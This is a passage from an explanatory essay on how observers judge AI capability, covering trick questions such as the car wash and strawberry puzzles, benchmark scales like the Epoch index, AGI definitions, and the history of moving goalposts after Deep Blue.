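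A right answer can therefore be as misleading as a wrong one. To find out why a model answered as it did, Li and colleagues recommend changing the question so that the right answer changes too. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk. The researchers built 100 pairs of everyday questions like this, each with an unstated requirement that applied in only one version. The table gives results for four of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions.

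| | Follows the requirement when it applies | Follows it when it doesn't apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models made the second mistake more often than they missed a requirement that applied. A test with only trick questions would not have shown this and would have overrated every model.

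### Does the interface withhold something?

Some defenders of the chatbots called the car wash question unclear, because it never states where the car is. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, by the independent researcher Heejin Jo, tests whether missing information was the problem. Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different background instructions, 20 times each:

| Background instructions | Correct answers out of 20 |
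|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the car, including that it is parked in the driveway | 6 |
| Adviser, plus an instruction to state the situation, task, action and result in order | 17 |
| Adviser, the facts and the ordered steps | 19 |
| All of these, plus further context about the trip | 20 |

Missing facts were therefore only a small part of the problem. Telling the model to state the task before answering helped far more, although it gave the model no new information. Under that instruction, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

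When Jo asked the model with no background instructions how the car would get washed if its owner walked, it corrected itself 19 times out of 20. This is weaker evidence of competence because, as Jo acknowledges, the follow-up question nearly gives the answer away.

The product built around a model can also cause a failure. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same instruction to work through the steps in order, and the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the steps inside the much longer instructions of a job interview coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. One reply began by recommending walking, then went through the steps and correctly concluded that the car had to be there. Users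 of a commercial chatbot rarely see its background instructions, so they can't tell whether a silly answer comes from the model or the product.

The scoring can go wrong too. Jo's first scoring program looked only for the words "walk" and "drive", and gave a pass rate of 0% under every set of instructions.

These experiments are good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could use the relevant fact. They don't show that the instructions improved its judgement, because the instructions might have pushed it towards driving whatever the errand. A gift card version of the question would have tested this. Li and colleagues tried three general-purpose prompts on four other models, using their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small. But most of those models already did well on the trick versions, so they had less room to improve than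 Sonnet 4.5.

### Would people also slip?

Wunderlich had the data company Rapidata put the original question to 10,000 people, who chose between "walk" and "drive". Only 71.5% chose driving, the correct answer, so this supposedly trivial question had a human difficulty of about 0.29. Over ten tries, seven of the 53 models beat the human average. Most did far worse, including 33 that were never right.

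People who pay closer attention do better. The raters in Li and colleagues' study followed the unstated requirement 96% of the time, but they had received training, and the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. A fair human figure for the car wash question probably lies between the two figures. Either way, it is well below the perfect score people tend to imagine when they laugh at a machine's answer. Firestone warns against comparing machines with people at their best.

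### Do later models still fail?

Marina Danilevsky of IBM said that models had stopped failing the viral version because it was on Reddit and they had learned it. That was at best partly true, since 22 of the 35 models in a later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, still chose walking, while 12 chose driving. A newer model that passes the original question may have learned the answer and still have the weakness, so researchers need fresh questions with the same structure.

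Li and colleagues tested ten commercial models as they stood in July 2026. The five strongest missed an applicable requirement at most 4% of the time. But the ten models averaged only 73% success when the requirement was that some object be present, as in the car wash question, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 got 47% of its answers right on these questions. When the errand was having new tyres fitted across the street, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

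The July 2026 benchmark from Wu and colleagues is harder. Its questions describe impossible plans, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that could tempt a model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. A strong model had failed every one of these questions, so the gains between versions are more informative than the rates themselves.

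Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the common sense they need but fail to apply it. In 44% of its answers, GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem and then went ahead with the plan. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, more than 90% of the answers were correct. That is convincing for these cases, but the model had already mentioned the problem in all of them. The researchers didn't run the same check on answers that never mentioned it, which made up 31% of Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. In those cases the model may have lacked the knowledge.

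Neither study includes the models released in the autumn of 2026. The gains from one model version to the next suggest that the newest models will do better, but it is still unclear whether they reliably handle new variants of the trap.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024, people shared screenshots of leading chatbots answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The fourth check largely explains this mistake, though it looks at least as foolish as the car wash answer.

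Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are common chunks of characters, and replaces each token with a number. The model may receive "strawberry" as one token or a few, and none of them shows its letters. A comparable test for people would be to show them a code number for a fruit and ask how many r's are in its name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, prompt format and output restrictions among the factors that can affect a model's performance. Typing the word with spaces between the letters usually gives each letter its own token, which makes the letters easier to count. A model that can run a short program can avoid the difficulty altogether.

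Tokens don't fully explain why chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Chatbots could usually spell the word, so they had learned which letters it contains, but they still had to count them. Counting was also the main issue in a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Models that could complete patterns of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool.

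The best models failed the strawberry question for only a few months after it went viral. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which usually got it right. The underlying difficulty lasted longer, and in August 2025 users reported that GPT-5 had miscounted the b's in "blueberry". The weakness also affects other tasks that depend on spelling, which may partly explain why so many models missed common words in the Spelling Bee.

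### General weaknesses and local quirks

A failure probably reflects a general weakness if it persists when the question is reworded and repeated, and also appears in new questions with the same structure but a different subject. The car wash failure meets this standard. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on 142 questions with unstated requirements. The models averaged 61.5% when the requirement was that an object be present, and 82% to 93% on other kinds of requirements. Many models give too much weight to an obvious detail and too little to something the user didn't need to spell out. This weakness could affect many kinds of practical advice, but it is far from a complete lack of common sense.

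Miscounting letters is a local quirk, because it depends on how the text reaches the model and largely disappears when that changes. It matters to people who need letters counted, but it is very weak evidence about a model's ability to reason about law or physics.

A failure can also show a real lack of competence that is limited to a narrow range of cases. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards but failed on a board that was one move from finished. The interface wasn't hiding any competence, and the model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. It had learned from random boards, and only about one in three million of those is within 20 moves of the solution.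 An observer who began with the easiest board would see the failure immediately and might conclude that the model couldn't play at all, even though tests on random boards would almost never reveal it.

Observers who don't look beyond the anecdote make different mistakes with quirks and general weaknesses. If they take a quirk for a general weakness, they underestimate the system on every task the quirk doesn't affect. If the weakness is general, they may underestimate or overestimate the system. They may treat a tendency to overlook one kind of requirement as proof that the system can't reason, or they may see a new model pass the famous question and assume the weakness is gone, when the same model would still tell someone to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to their car.

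## How the choice of tasks changes how fast AI seems to improve

Two people can each test AI carefully and still disagree about how fast it is improving because they gave it different tasks. Karpathy described such a disagreement in an April 2026 post, where he warned of "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" (quoted in Axios, *The three realities of AI*, 2026).

In Karpathy's account, many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and now laugh at its silly mistakes, such as its voice mode getting the car wash question wrong in videos. A second group pays for the newest models and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics and research. These then included GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. People ran them inside Codex and Claude Code, tools that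 let a model write files and run programs by itself. This group had watched models finish programming work that would take a person days or weeks. Karpathy thought both groups were describing real experiences and talking past each other.

The groups differ both in the system they use and in what they ask of it, and Karpathy treated these as separate causes. Someone who paid $200 a month for the best model but used it only for searching, writing and advice would still miss much of the progress, because the biggest recent gains were in technical work. (Programs and proofs are easier to check automatically during training, and businesses pay more for them.)

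The first cause can hide progress completely. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, although people naturally expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. When asked, voice mode gives its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, which places it in the generation of GPT-4o. A model's answers about itself aren't always reliable, but if this one is right, someone who tried voice mode in late 2024 and again in April 2026 was testing nearly the same model twice and would have found almost no improvement on any set of tasks.

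Most users are closer to the first group than the second. In July 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), and American adults most commonly used chatbots to look things up. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports Karpathy's estimates from October: about 6 billion people have barely used a language model, 1 to 2 billion use free tools, 20 million use the best public models professionally, and perhaps 5,000 work inside the companies with systems that nobody else can try. IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* notes that he made these figures deliberately rough. He also wrote that most professionals still see only a modest benefit, so paying for a good model doesn't necessarily put someone in the impressed group.

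The groups are changing quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew Research Center found that about one in four adults used chatbots daily as early as February, so the level seems to depend on how pollsters ask. But Edelman's two figures come from the same series of polls.

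### Light and heavy users in surveys

People who use AI more tend to think more highly of it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans and found that proficient users had a higher opinion of AI's capabilities than casual users, who had a higher opinion than non-users. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers 1,260 researchers, of whom 81% had tried AI in their research but only 20% regularly used coding agents, which write and run an analysis by themselves. The agent users were more optimistic than the others that AI helps people write publishable papers. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. Those who used AI more, or used Claude Code or Codex, reported larger gains.

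These surveys can't show that using AI changes people's minds, because enthusiasts probably choose to use it more. Anthropic recruited its researchers for a study that offered them Claude accounts, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that 61% of personal "power users" rely on AI more than when they began, compared with 19% of light users, but people become power users by relying on AI more.

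People on paid plans also tend to use AI for different work. In Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), 38% of employed people on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for themselves and 76% of those whose employers paid. Some tasks aren't open to free users. Eadicicco (2026), in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, notes that Anthropic offered its Cowork agent only to subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Free and paying users could therefore disagree about AI because of differences in the models, the tasks or the people.

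Heavy users see more of what an AI system can do, but they aren't necessarily better judges of how much it helps them. In an early 2025 study by METR, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains in the new survey than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from only two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

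METR also asked how the gain had changed over time. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so it could reflect how they now think about early 2025 rather than what they would have reported then.

When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median answer was a factor of 3. METR expected the figure for speed to be higher than the one for value, because people take on jobs that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour having AI build an interactive chart that would otherwise have taken days, even though the project hardly needed it. Because users' tasks change along with the systems, it is hard for users to judge progress from their own experience.

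### An invented example

Suppose a new model replaces an old one, and their success rates on four kinds of task are as follows:

| Kind of task | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Programming | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Everyday questions | 92% | 95% | 3 points |
| Errands | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

How much improvement a user sees depends on $w_i$, the share of their requests that are of kind $i$, and on the old and new success rates $s_i$:

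$$\text{gain} = \sum_i w_i\,(s_i^{\text{new}} - s_i^{\text{old}})$$

One user asks everyday questions 80% of the time and plans errands the other 20%. Their gain is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5, or 3.4 points. With the same two models, a programmer whose requests are 10% mathematics, 70% programming and 20% everyday questions gains 42.6 points, more than twelve times as much.

With the new model, the first user's success rate rises from 81.6% to 85.0%, and the programmer's rises from 41.4% to 84.0%. If asked how often AI gets things right, they would now give almost the same answer. But they disagree about how fast it is improving, so they will probably disagree about the forecast too.

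The old model already handled 81.6% of the first user's requests, so even a perfect model could have added only 18.4 percentage points. This user is right that AI has hardly improved for them, but wrong to conclude that it has hardly improved in general. The programmer can make the opposite mistake by telling the first user to expect dramatic improvement.

Changing habits can hide even a large gain. Suppose the programmer hadn't trusted the old model with much programming, so that 90% of their requests were everyday questions and 10% were programming. The old model would then have succeeded 85.8% of the time. With the new model and the new mix of requests, the success rate is 84.0%. If the programmer noticed only how often the AI failed, they would think it had become slightly worse, when they were actually giving it much harder work. Something like this may be common, since Axios cites an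 Anthropic report that experienced users attempt harder tasks. But those users also succeed more often, so their skill seems to make up for at least some of the added difficulty.

No set of weights is neutral. Morris and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the tasks for judging a model: abilities from the psychology of intelligence, such as memory and reasoning; practical skills, such as writing and coding; or the tasks people use AI for. They warn that the third lags behind what AI can do, though it sounds the most realistic. People give AI little of the work it does badly, so in the example, programming would have had a low weight until after the model had become good at it.

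### Peak, average and floor

The same problem arises when researchers measure progress deliberately, because they have to decide which results count. Morris and colleagues start with a jaggedness profile, a bar chart that shows how many human standard deviations a model is above or below the human average on each task. On the two tasks described earlier, the jaggedness index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the profile became smoother. For both models, mathematics was the peak and the visual puzzles were the floor. The size of the improvement depends on which part of the profile an observer looks at:

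| Rule for judging | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 1.99 | 2.29 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Floor | −1.02 | 0.47 | 1.49 |

An observer who followed only the weakest task would have seen the most progress, five times as much as one who followed only the strongest task. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that AI keeps getting better at what it already does well while its weaknesses remain.

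The gain at the peak is small partly because the exam has a maximum score. A perfect 15 would give a $z$ of only 2.50, so no later model can improve on Gemini 3 Pro by more than 0.21, even if it is much better at mathematics. If the models were compared with ordinary adults, both would be at the cap of 3, and the gain at the peak would be zero. A falling index may therefore mean that a model's weakest abilities are catching up with its strongest, or only that the test can no longer measure improvement in the strongest.

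Peak and floor also depend on how many tasks someone tries. Adding a task can raise the peak or lower the floor, but never the reverse. If a critic tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original two tasks, and then tested Gemini 3 Pro on those two plus a new one where it scored −2, the floor would appear to have fallen by about one standard deviation, even though Gemini 3 Pro had done better on both original tasks. People who look for new failures in each new model make this comparison without realising it. Changing the tasks can also make an average misleading, but one extra task affects it less when there are many others.

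Morris and colleagues also propose comparing the profile from benchmarks with the one that users perceive, though they don't do this themselves. The two can differ because users don't know how to get the best from a model, or because the benchmarks don't resemble users' tasks. The comparison would be a useful test of Karpathy's account, especially if researchers gave both groups the same model.

Which rule is best for a user depends partly on what mistakes cost. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) compares an uneven system, H, which is better on average, with a more regular one, L, which has less extreme failures. A user should prefer the uneven system if

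$$q\,(m_L - m_H) > \phi\,(v_H - v_L)$$

Here $m$ is the average size of a system's errors across tasks, and $v$ is the average of their squares, which gives extra weight to the worst tasks. $q$ is large when mistakes do little harm, and $\phi$ sets how much extreme failures matter. Suppose system H has an error of 0 on nine tasks and 10 on the tenth, while system L has an error of 2 on every task. Then H has a lower $m$ (1 rather than 2) but a higher $v$ (10 rather than 4). With $\phi$ at 1, H is better for users whose $q$ is above 6, and L is better for the rest. If H replaced L as this year's model, a user for whom mistakes are very harmful could correctly call the change a step backwards, while most people correctly called it progress.

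### Many benchmarks on one scale

Models eventually score near the maximum on any single benchmark, as they did on the mathematics exam. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining benchmarks, currently 41 of them, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. It applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory, treating models as test-takers and whole benchmarks as single questions. A model's expected score therefore depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope (called discrimination in the earlier formula).

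Two hypothetical benchmarks, each with a slope of 1, illustrate how the joining works. On the older one, model A scores 27%, one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and model B scores 88%, two units above it, so B is three units more capable than A. On the newer one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, so C is two units more capable than B. C is therefore five units more capable than A, although they have no test in common, and the newer benchmark is three units harder than the older one. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once.

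Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a value, and that value can shift when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested the model. Developers sometimes publish only flattering results, a problem Epoch AI reduces by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Developers also sometimes train their models with particular benchmarks in mind, which Epoch AI acknowledges may make some models look more capable than they are.

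The index solves the problem of saturation, but its value still depends on how much weight each task gets. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Using unsaturated benchmarks helps tell the best models apart, but it favours tasks where models still have a lot to gain. Everyday questions that a model already gets 92% right would contribute little, so the index is likely to be closer to the programmer's experience than to the other user's. A model that is excellent at one specialised kind of work can also get a low value, because most of the benchmarks test something else.

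Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a value of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall value of 160. But Epoch AI puts these indices on the same scale as the general one, so a model's values in mathematics and software don't show how hard the two subjects are for people.

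### The problem of units

A scale can put models in the right order without showing how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an online forum, argues that every existing measure of AI capability has this limitation. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a rise from 130 to 140 on the Epoch index may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. However, Epoch AI considers the index linear in this sense, at least in theory.

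The choice of measure affects whether progress looks steady or explosive. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about a doubling of this horizon. By that rule, a model 20 points ahead can handle tasks about 16 times as long. Progress is close to a straight line on a chart of the index but curves sharply upwards on a chart of time horizons. The essay treats these as much the same picture with a differently stretched axis, and argues that neither shows the true shape. If capability grew in proportion to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been larger than all the progress before it.

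The essay first criticizes the index's S-shaped formula. Epoch AI chose the standard logistic curve by convention. Other curves fit the scores about as well, and the choice determines how many units separate a score of 27% from one of 88%. This is a minor complaint on its own, because the general trend would look similar with most reasonable curves. A more serious complaint is that the formula assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Benchmark designers also try to write tests that separate the current best models. If they began covering a wider or narrower range of ability, the change in tests could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

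The invented example has the same difficulty. Errands seem to have improved more in percentage points, gaining 5 while everyday questions gained 3. But everyday questions improved more in log-odds, the unit used by the Rasch formula and the Epoch index. They gained 0.50 and errands gained 0.20, because going from 92% to 95% removes more than a third of the remaining failures. Both units are valid. A user with a hundred errands cares about the five extra successes, while a company answering a million everyday questions may care more about cutting its complaints by a third.

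The objection is strong against claims that AI in general is speeding up, slowing down or twice as capable as before, because such claims need a unit of capability. It does not apply to the order of the models or to gaps in time between them. If a model released in December matches the best model of June, it is six months behind on any scale that keeps the order. Nor does the objection apply to results on stated tasks. The programmer's extra 42.6 successes per hundred requests are a count, whatever they imply about intelligence. So it is safer to describe progress by naming the tasks and dates than by giving the slope of a line on a chart.

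### Definitions of general AI

Anyone defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, also has to choose whether to judge a system by its weakest, average or strongest abilities. Morris and colleagues rate a system's progress towards AGI by how well it does across its weaker abilities, so its strengths exceed its overall rating.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures progress with an average. It weights equally ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. A system counts as AGI at 100%, which requires full marks on every ability, including its weakest. Below 100%, however, the average can rise even if the weakest ability doesn't improve.

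GPT-5's average score was 30 points above GPT-4's. The best score rose by 20 points, from GPT-4's 80% on general knowledge to GPT-5's 100% on both mathematics and reading and writing. The lowest score didn't rise, because both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers learning and retaining new information from recent experience. The lowest score therefore makes progress look slowest here, whereas it made progress look fastest for the two Gemini models. It also doesn't reflect the fall in the number of zeros, from four of the ten abilities for GPT-4 to one for GPT-5.

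A strict floor rule, which scores a system by its weakest ability, ignores improvements in all the others. An average can hide a weakness, since good marks in mathematics can make up for having no memory. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by publishing all ten scores beside the total. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they don't claim that a system's total predicts how much work it could automate.

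OpenAI's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Unlike either rule, it counts the kinds of work where AI does better than people. A system could meet this definition while being very bad at a large minority of jobs, and Morris and colleagues might then place the same system at a low level. They recognise the danger in their own rule, since very uneven systems could transform some parts of the economy long before the floor reaches a human level, and anyone who tracked only the floor would be surprised.

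## How standards change after a machine meets them

Everyday ideas of intelligence, unlike written definitions of AGI, often change while people are applying them. Once a machine can do a task, many people stop counting that task as a sign of intelligence, a tendency known as the AI effect. Someone who always does this can watch AI meet one standard after another without ever thinking more highly of it. But people are right to change a test that turns out to measure less than they thought.

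Before any computer could play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that most people thought skilful chess required thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." The better-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," appears in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In his *CV*, Tesler corrects the wording and explains that he was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and who therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

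Tesler's version concerns what people count as intelligence, while Hofstadter's concerns what they call AI. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck wrote about the second in *Machines Who Think*, calling it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. For example, turning a scanned page into editable text was once a hard problem in AI. Hoekenga (2007) recounts in *Mind over Machine* that people stopped thinking of the software as AI once it came free with every scanner.

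Companies relabel their work too. In 1997 IBM said on its website that its chess computer, Deep Blue, did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, replied that the machine's main method was one of the oldest in AI. IBM seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought, but Korf suspected that the company also wanted to avoid a label with a bad reputation. The label's reputation has since recovered, and IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* now links the machine to a future in which AI could simulate human thinking.

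Korf worried that if every success is no longer called AI, only the failures will remain in the field. Anyone who judges AI's record by what people still call AI will then underestimate it. Ten years later he told Hoekenga that he was less concerned, because "natural philosophy" had also split into physics, biology and other sciences, and nobody thought less of science as a result.

### What a chess champion was supposed to show

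Chess is a good case because people said in advance what a winning machine would prove. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes how widely people saw chess skill as a sign of general intelligence. Herbert Simon thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everybody at chess would also have general intelligence. He wrote that such a program might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Ten years later Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat one of Deep Blue's predecessors. According to Hoekenga, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he considered impossible.

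Kasparov first played Deep Blue in February 1996, losing the opening game but winning the match 4–2. In his Time article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice in that first game as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch with two wins, one loss and three draws. During the second game it did not take a pawn that Kasparov had offered as bait, and he came to suspect that a human had helped it.

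### What people said after it won

Deep Blue could do nothing else on Kasparov's list, and Hoekenga notes that no computer could in 2007 either. People therefore could not keep believing both that Deep Blue was narrow and that winning at chess required broad intelligence, and most gave up the second belief.

Hofstadter had done so before Kasparov lost a match. In The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story from February 1996, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. A program could bypass deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings. He had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative art, but now thought that only the other two required a soul. (Ensmenger places the remark about thought after the 1997 match, which makes it look like a reaction to the final defeat.)

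Others found Kasparov's 1997 loss easy to dismiss. Johnson, in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer*, described the reassuring view that Kasparov might as well have tried to outrun a train. The computer engineer Daniel Hillis wrote in Newsweek that being the best at chess had turned out to matter less to human identity than people had thought, and that life would go on.

Some critics had never accepted chess as a test of intelligence. The philosopher John Searle called chess trivial in 1996 because both players can see everything that matters, and he compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, had criticised the whole approach since the 1960s, and told Hoekenga in 2007 that he still thought the match showed nothing interesting about intelligence. Neither abandoned a standard because a machine had met it. Sceptics as a group can seem to change their minds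 when one proposed chess as a test and another rejects it, so showing that someone moved the goalposts requires comparing that person's views from before and after a machine met the standard.

Enthusiasts can also change their standards. Ensmenger reports that in 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell insisted that a chess program had to choose good moves for the right reasons, because its purpose was to simulate human thought. By 1996 Simon admitted he hadn't expected brute force to enable computers to match people. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it also recognised and discarded useless lines of play. That standard is arguably easier to meet than his original one.

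### How a machine can pass without the ability

The best defence of changing a standard is that a system may pass a test without the ability that the test was meant to detect. Deep Blue's method, which goes back to Shannon's paper, shows how this can happen. A program first needs a formula that scores a position $P$. Shannon gave an example, shortened here:

$$f(P) = 9(Q-Q') + 5(R-R') + 3(B-B'+N-N') + (p-p') + 0.1(M-M') + \dots$$

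The letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and available moves, and the same letters with a prime count Black's. The program tries each of its moves $i$ and each possible reply $j$, and scores the resulting position $P_{ij}$. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for it, and chooses the move with the best worst case:

$$\max_i \, \min_j \, f(P_{ij})$$

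In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. A stronger program looks further ahead in the same way.

Chess was a plausible test of human-like judgement only while computers were too slow to win without it. Shannon estimated about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, so looking three moves ahead for both sides means examining about a billion. At one per microsecond, the speed he assumed elsewhere in the paper, that would take about 17 minutes. Most early programmers therefore expected a good chess program to need some judgement about which moves were worth examining. Deep Blue could examine a billion positions in five seconds. It had some of that judgement too, in a scoring formula of up to 8,000 factors that its programmers set mostly by hand with advice from grandmasters.

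Deep Blue's limits were easy to demonstrate. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the first match, lists questions the program couldn't answer, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.) Deep Blue's method was also of little use for other problems. Researchers had called chess the drosophila, or fruit fly, of AI because they hoped it would teach them about thought in general, as fruit flies had taught biologists about heredity. After the 1997 match, John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained that they had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing.

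Bayes' rule shows how much a shortcut can matter. Let $g$ be the probability, before the test, that a system has broad ability. Let $p_b$ be the chance that a broad system passes and $p_n$ the chance that a narrow one does. After a pass, the probability of broad ability is

$$P(\text{broad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{g\,p_b}{g\,p_b + (1-g)\,p_n}$$

Suppose that the prior probability of broad ability, $g$, is 10% and that a broad system passes the test 90% of the time. If narrow systems pass only 1% of the time ($p_n$ = 1%), a pass raises the probability of broad ability to 91%. If engineers find a shortcut that lets narrow systems pass 60% of the time, a pass raises it only to 14%. An observer who learns about the shortcut should therefore give less weight to a pass. They should also give less weight to past failures, since a failure now lowers the odds of broad ability fourfold instead of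 tenfold. The shortcut is no reason to deny the progress at chess, because the machine still plays better than anybody.

### "It's only searching"

Many commentators argued that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it searched blindly. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, accepted that the machine was too narrow to be truly intelligent but rejected this argument. He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that aren't intelligent, such as the activity of a single neuron.

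McDermott asked readers to suppose that grandmasters unconsciously compare each position with 10,000 that they have studied. The right position just occurs to them, and people call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, anybody could watch it check the positions one by one, and it would seem as mechanical as Deep Blue. People who deny that any process they can follow step by step is intelligent will never find intelligence in a machine they understand. McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

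McDermott's argument is convincing, but how a machine succeeds can still be good evidence of what else it will be able to do. David Stork, who works on pattern recognition, told Hoekenga that brute force suits problems that engineers can divide into separate parts but doesn't work for vision. That is a reason to doubt that Deep Blue's skill would extend beyond chess, without calling the skill fake. The same reasoning is harder to apply to language models because nobody wrote their methods by hand. Users mostly have to try other tasks to find out how far a skill extends.

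### What people value after reading about AI

Tesler suggested that people redefine intelligence to protect their idea of what makes humans special. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a related idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. They listed ten traits they thought people share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). In a first survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was much larger for the distinctive traits.

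About 800 others then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Further experiments tested whether the effect came from thinking of any non-human thing as human, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, just mentioning that AI was advancing produced the effect.

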